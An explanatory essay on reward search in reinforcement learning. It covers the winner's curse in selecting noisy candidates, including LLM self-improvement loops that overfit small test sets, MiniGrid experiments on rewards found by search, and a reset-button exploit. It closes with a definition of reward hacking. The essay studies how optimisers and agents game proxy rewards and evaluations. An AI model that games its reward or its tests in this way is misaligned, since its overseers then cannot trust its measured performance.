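In the search, every CMA-ES finalist scored higher than every random-search finalist. On new seeds, the order was completely reversed.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because good luck helps a candidate come first. This is the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Suppose that the true scores of K candidates have a standard deviation of s, that independent measurement errors have a standard deviation of e, and that both follow a normal distribution. The winner's score is then too high by an average of

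```
κ_K · e² / √( s² + e² )
```

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. If s and e are both 0.05, the best of 16 candidates looks about 0.063 better than it is. More runs per candidate reduce e, while more candidates increase κ_K.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better. When the models chose between versions using the same 16 test questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on questions the search had not used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Over whole runs, stricter rules for accepting a new version did no better than keeping the highest scorer. These were searches over instructions, but searches in which a language model writes reward functions also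 keep the highest scorer of each round.

In the MiniGrid search, a six-run score of the selected CMA-ES reward has a standard error of about 0.057, judging by the variation between seeds in later tests. The CMA-ES finalists' scores fell by 0.096 to 0.179, a large drop but not implausible for the best of 120 candidates. The winner's curse should also have lowered the random-search finalists' scores, but all three rose. Metoyer did not test why. The two methods' finalists were tested on different new seeds, and one set may have been easier. Lucky seeds could also have raised several CMA-ES scores together, because candidates in the same generation, such as 92 and 94, shared seeds during the search.

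*Quantity vs. Quality* (2020), a paper on tuning learning settings, points out that noise can mislead a search about where to look next and which candidate to choose at the end. Random search avoids the first problem because its draws don't depend on earlier scores. Retesting helps with the second, but choosing the best retest score is another selection, so an unbiased estimate needs a third set of seeds. Metoyer used 20 more seeds per task for the final evaluation.

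### A task the search never used

The final evaluation added a held-out task, KeyCorridorS3R2. The agent has to open a side room to get a key and then unlock another door to reach its target. Metoyer compared the two selected rewards with the task reward alone, with a bonus for views the agent has rarely seen in the episode, and with a reward from an earlier study. The table gives the average area under the learning curve and, in brackets, how many of the 20 seeds solved the task:

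| Reward | KeyCorridor (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Selected by random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Task reward alone | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Reward from the earlier study | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

Agents learned far more on the held-out task with either searched reward than with the task reward alone. But even with the better searched reward, only four seeds solved the task, meaning that each averaged a success rate of at least 90% at the end of training.

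The rewards found by CMA-ES and random search were statistically indistinguishable on the training tasks, but the CMA-ES reward did clearly better on the held-out task. The random-search reward had the higher retest score, so a designer choosing by that score would have picked the reward that transferred less well. This comparison covers only one pair of rewards and one held-out task, so it can't show which search method generally finds more transferable rewards.

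The reward from the earlier study did best on KeyCorridor, at least partly because Metoyer had set it up by hand for that kind of task. There it gives the agent credit for new views, for picking up keys and for opening the door that was locked at the start, but not for other pickups or doors, and all its needs refill. On UnlockPickup, where it credits any pickup or door change, it did much worse than the rewards found by search.

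Metoyer suggests that the searched rewards fail to guide the agent past the first door. One toggle empties the toggle need for the rest of the episode. That is enough for the one-door training tasks, but on KeyCorridor the agent may use up the need on the side room's door and get no reward for unlocking the locked door. The hand-wired reward differs from the searched ones in both its events and its refilling, so the experiment doesn't show which difference was responsible. If the explanation is right, adding a two-door task to the search would help more than adding seeds.

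Zheng and colleagues gave their learned rewards to new agents in the same room, and the rewards still worked. Metoyer instead changed the task but kept the same learner.

### Other learners, and tuning by hand

A reward can also be fitted too closely to a learner, even when people design it. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward tables in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. For each table, they trained ten Q-learning agents at each of several settings, then ranked the tables by how long the agents stayed fed.

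Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are the same and around 0 if they are unrelated. When rewards were ranked under discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, τ between the two rankings was 0.07, so they put two rewards in the same order only about 54% of the time. Between learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05, τ was 0.11. For 107 rewards tested with four learning algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

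Noise lowers these correlations, because an average over ten agents is imprecise. But noise can't explain the largest differences, which persisted when Booth and colleagues retested them with 1,000 agents per setting. For example, one reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. It led to about 94,000 fed steps over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with 0.99.

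Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task, with a bonus for the ten best. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. The researchers later tested all these rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. They said a participant had *overfitted* if, with at least one algorithm, a reward the participant had rejected produced over 20,000 more fed steps than the final choice across 5,000 episodes, or over four more per episode.

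By that measure, 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted. These 22 had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layouts. One participant rejected a reward that earned about 138,000 fed steps with DDQN, a variant of deep Q-learning, and submitted one that earned about 1,000. This criterion for overfitting is easy to meet, because one better result with any of three algorithms is enough, and participants who tried more rewards had more chances to get one.

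Many of the rewards were also wrong for the task. For 53% of participants, the best policy under the submitted reward did worse than the best possible policy in at least one layout. Under one reward, the best policy was to keep drinking for ever. A reward whose best policy is suboptimal could still help a bounded agent, as in Fish-or-Bait, but here all the algorithms could learn directly from the objective reward.

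Automated tuning can also overfit to the seeds it uses. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found this for learning settings such as the learning rate in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, and they recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. In their experiments, automated methods matched or beat grid search with less than a twelfth of the computation, though some methods were unreliable. With all 11 PPO settings to tune on the acrobot, one population-based method averaged 305 steps to finish the task, compared with 81 in the best run of a manual sweep.

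Those results concern settings and apply to rewards only by analogy. The analogy is close because Booth and colleagues recommend treating the reward an agent learns from as another setting, separate from the reward that defines the task. In their survey, 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their latest reward by trial and error. A person who tries four rewards is less likely to choose one that only did well by luck than a program that tries 240, but the program can easily retest its best candidates on new seeds and with other learners. Booth and colleagues also suggest optimising the reward and the other settings together, because systems like AutoRL, which fix the reward before searching for a network, may settle on a reward that suits only the first network.

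### A reset button the search never saw

One of MiniGrid's seven actions, "done", does nothing in DoorKey. For the last test, Metoyer changed this action to set all four needs to zero, and trained new agents with the CMA-ES reward. With the reset, the area under the learning curve fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of seeds that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4.

Pressing the button produces a reward because the reward measures a fall in need, whatever caused it. At the start of an episode, every need is at 0.5, so V is 0.25 times the sum of the four weights, or 0.64. One press reduces V to zero and gives the agent the full 0.64 at once. Without the button, the agent would have to see something new, pick up an object, drop it and open a door to get the same reward.

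Pressing repeatedly pays very little more. Before discounting, the need rewards over an episode add up to

```
(V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + ... + (V_{T−1} − V_T)  =  V₀ − V_T  ≤  0.64
```

Solving the task quickly adds nearly 1 to this, so the best plan is to press early and then solve the task.

The agents failed to learn that plan. One likely reason is that only the need for new views refills in this reward's formula. After a press, the first pickup and the first toggle no longer earn any reward, so the agents lose the guidance that the search had found. That would explain a fall to 0.286, the level reached with the task reward alone. The agents did even worse than that, though the two tests used different seeds.

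The earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), found the same failure with a hand-designed reward based on three needs. In DoorKey, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 seeds with a reset button and in 71 of 80 without it. An episode that failed the task could earn at most 0.75, while each of 200 sampled layouts had a solution that earned at least 1.46. The trained agents acted almost at random, yet they collected 93–96% of the maximum need reward. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that frequent small rewards for pressing the button drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Late in training, agents with the CMA-ES reward pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice.

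In the earlier study, all 20 seeds solved DoorKey again with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but only three did with a penalty of 0.01. A search could also have rejected rewards that fail this way, but only if some of its environments had included the button. Metoyer tested the button on one task with one reward found by search, and pressing carried no penalty, so other rewards may be less vulnerable.

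Designers can add the exploits they anticipate to the search environments, but finding the others is harder. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method for finding environments in which a designed reward might lead to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise the reward. In simulated driving, the method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars, where the designed reward led to a crash.

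### Hacking the guiding reward or the objective

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define *reward hacking* as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance under the true reward. They call two rewards *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)     and     J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
```

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way round. If its reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible among policies that simply choose which rooms to clean.

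Such safe pairs are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them treats all policies as equal. An objective reward and the same reward with shaping added meet this condition. Most other searched rewards do not, including those that helped the trapped bird. However, a reward counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even though a particular agent may never make that change. A guiding reward can therefore be hackable and still be the best one for a bounded agent, but it becomes riskier with a stronger learner or a longer lifetime.

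During the search, the outer loop protects against hacking of the guiding reward, as in the chess example. This protection did not cover the reset button because the button appeared only after the search had ended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment that let an agent bypass the challenge, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The button could count as either, since the designer could penalise pressing it in the reward or remove it from the environment.

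If the objective reward itself is flawed, the outer loop favours candidate rewards whose agents exploit the flaw, as with the flailing humanoids in the BIRD experiments. New seeds don't help, because the same behaviour scores well every time.

The winner's curse formula also applies if e is the spread of errors in the objective instead of random noise. Choosing the best of 16 candidates instead of 4 then increases the expected overstatement by about 70%. Under the formula's assumptions, true performance also improves with more candidates, but by less than the score. True performance can fall if a few candidates exploit a large flaw in the objective. Skalse and colleagues describe cases from earlier studies in which the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

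A stronger outer loop therefore helps when the objective is sound, but is a risk otherwise. To detect the problem, the designer needs a measure that the search didn't use, such as the judgement of people who watch the trained agents. That measure can also be wrong. Muslimani and colleagues warn that their score for comparing a reward with a person's preferences becomes unreliable if the person's stated preferences differ from their actual ones.
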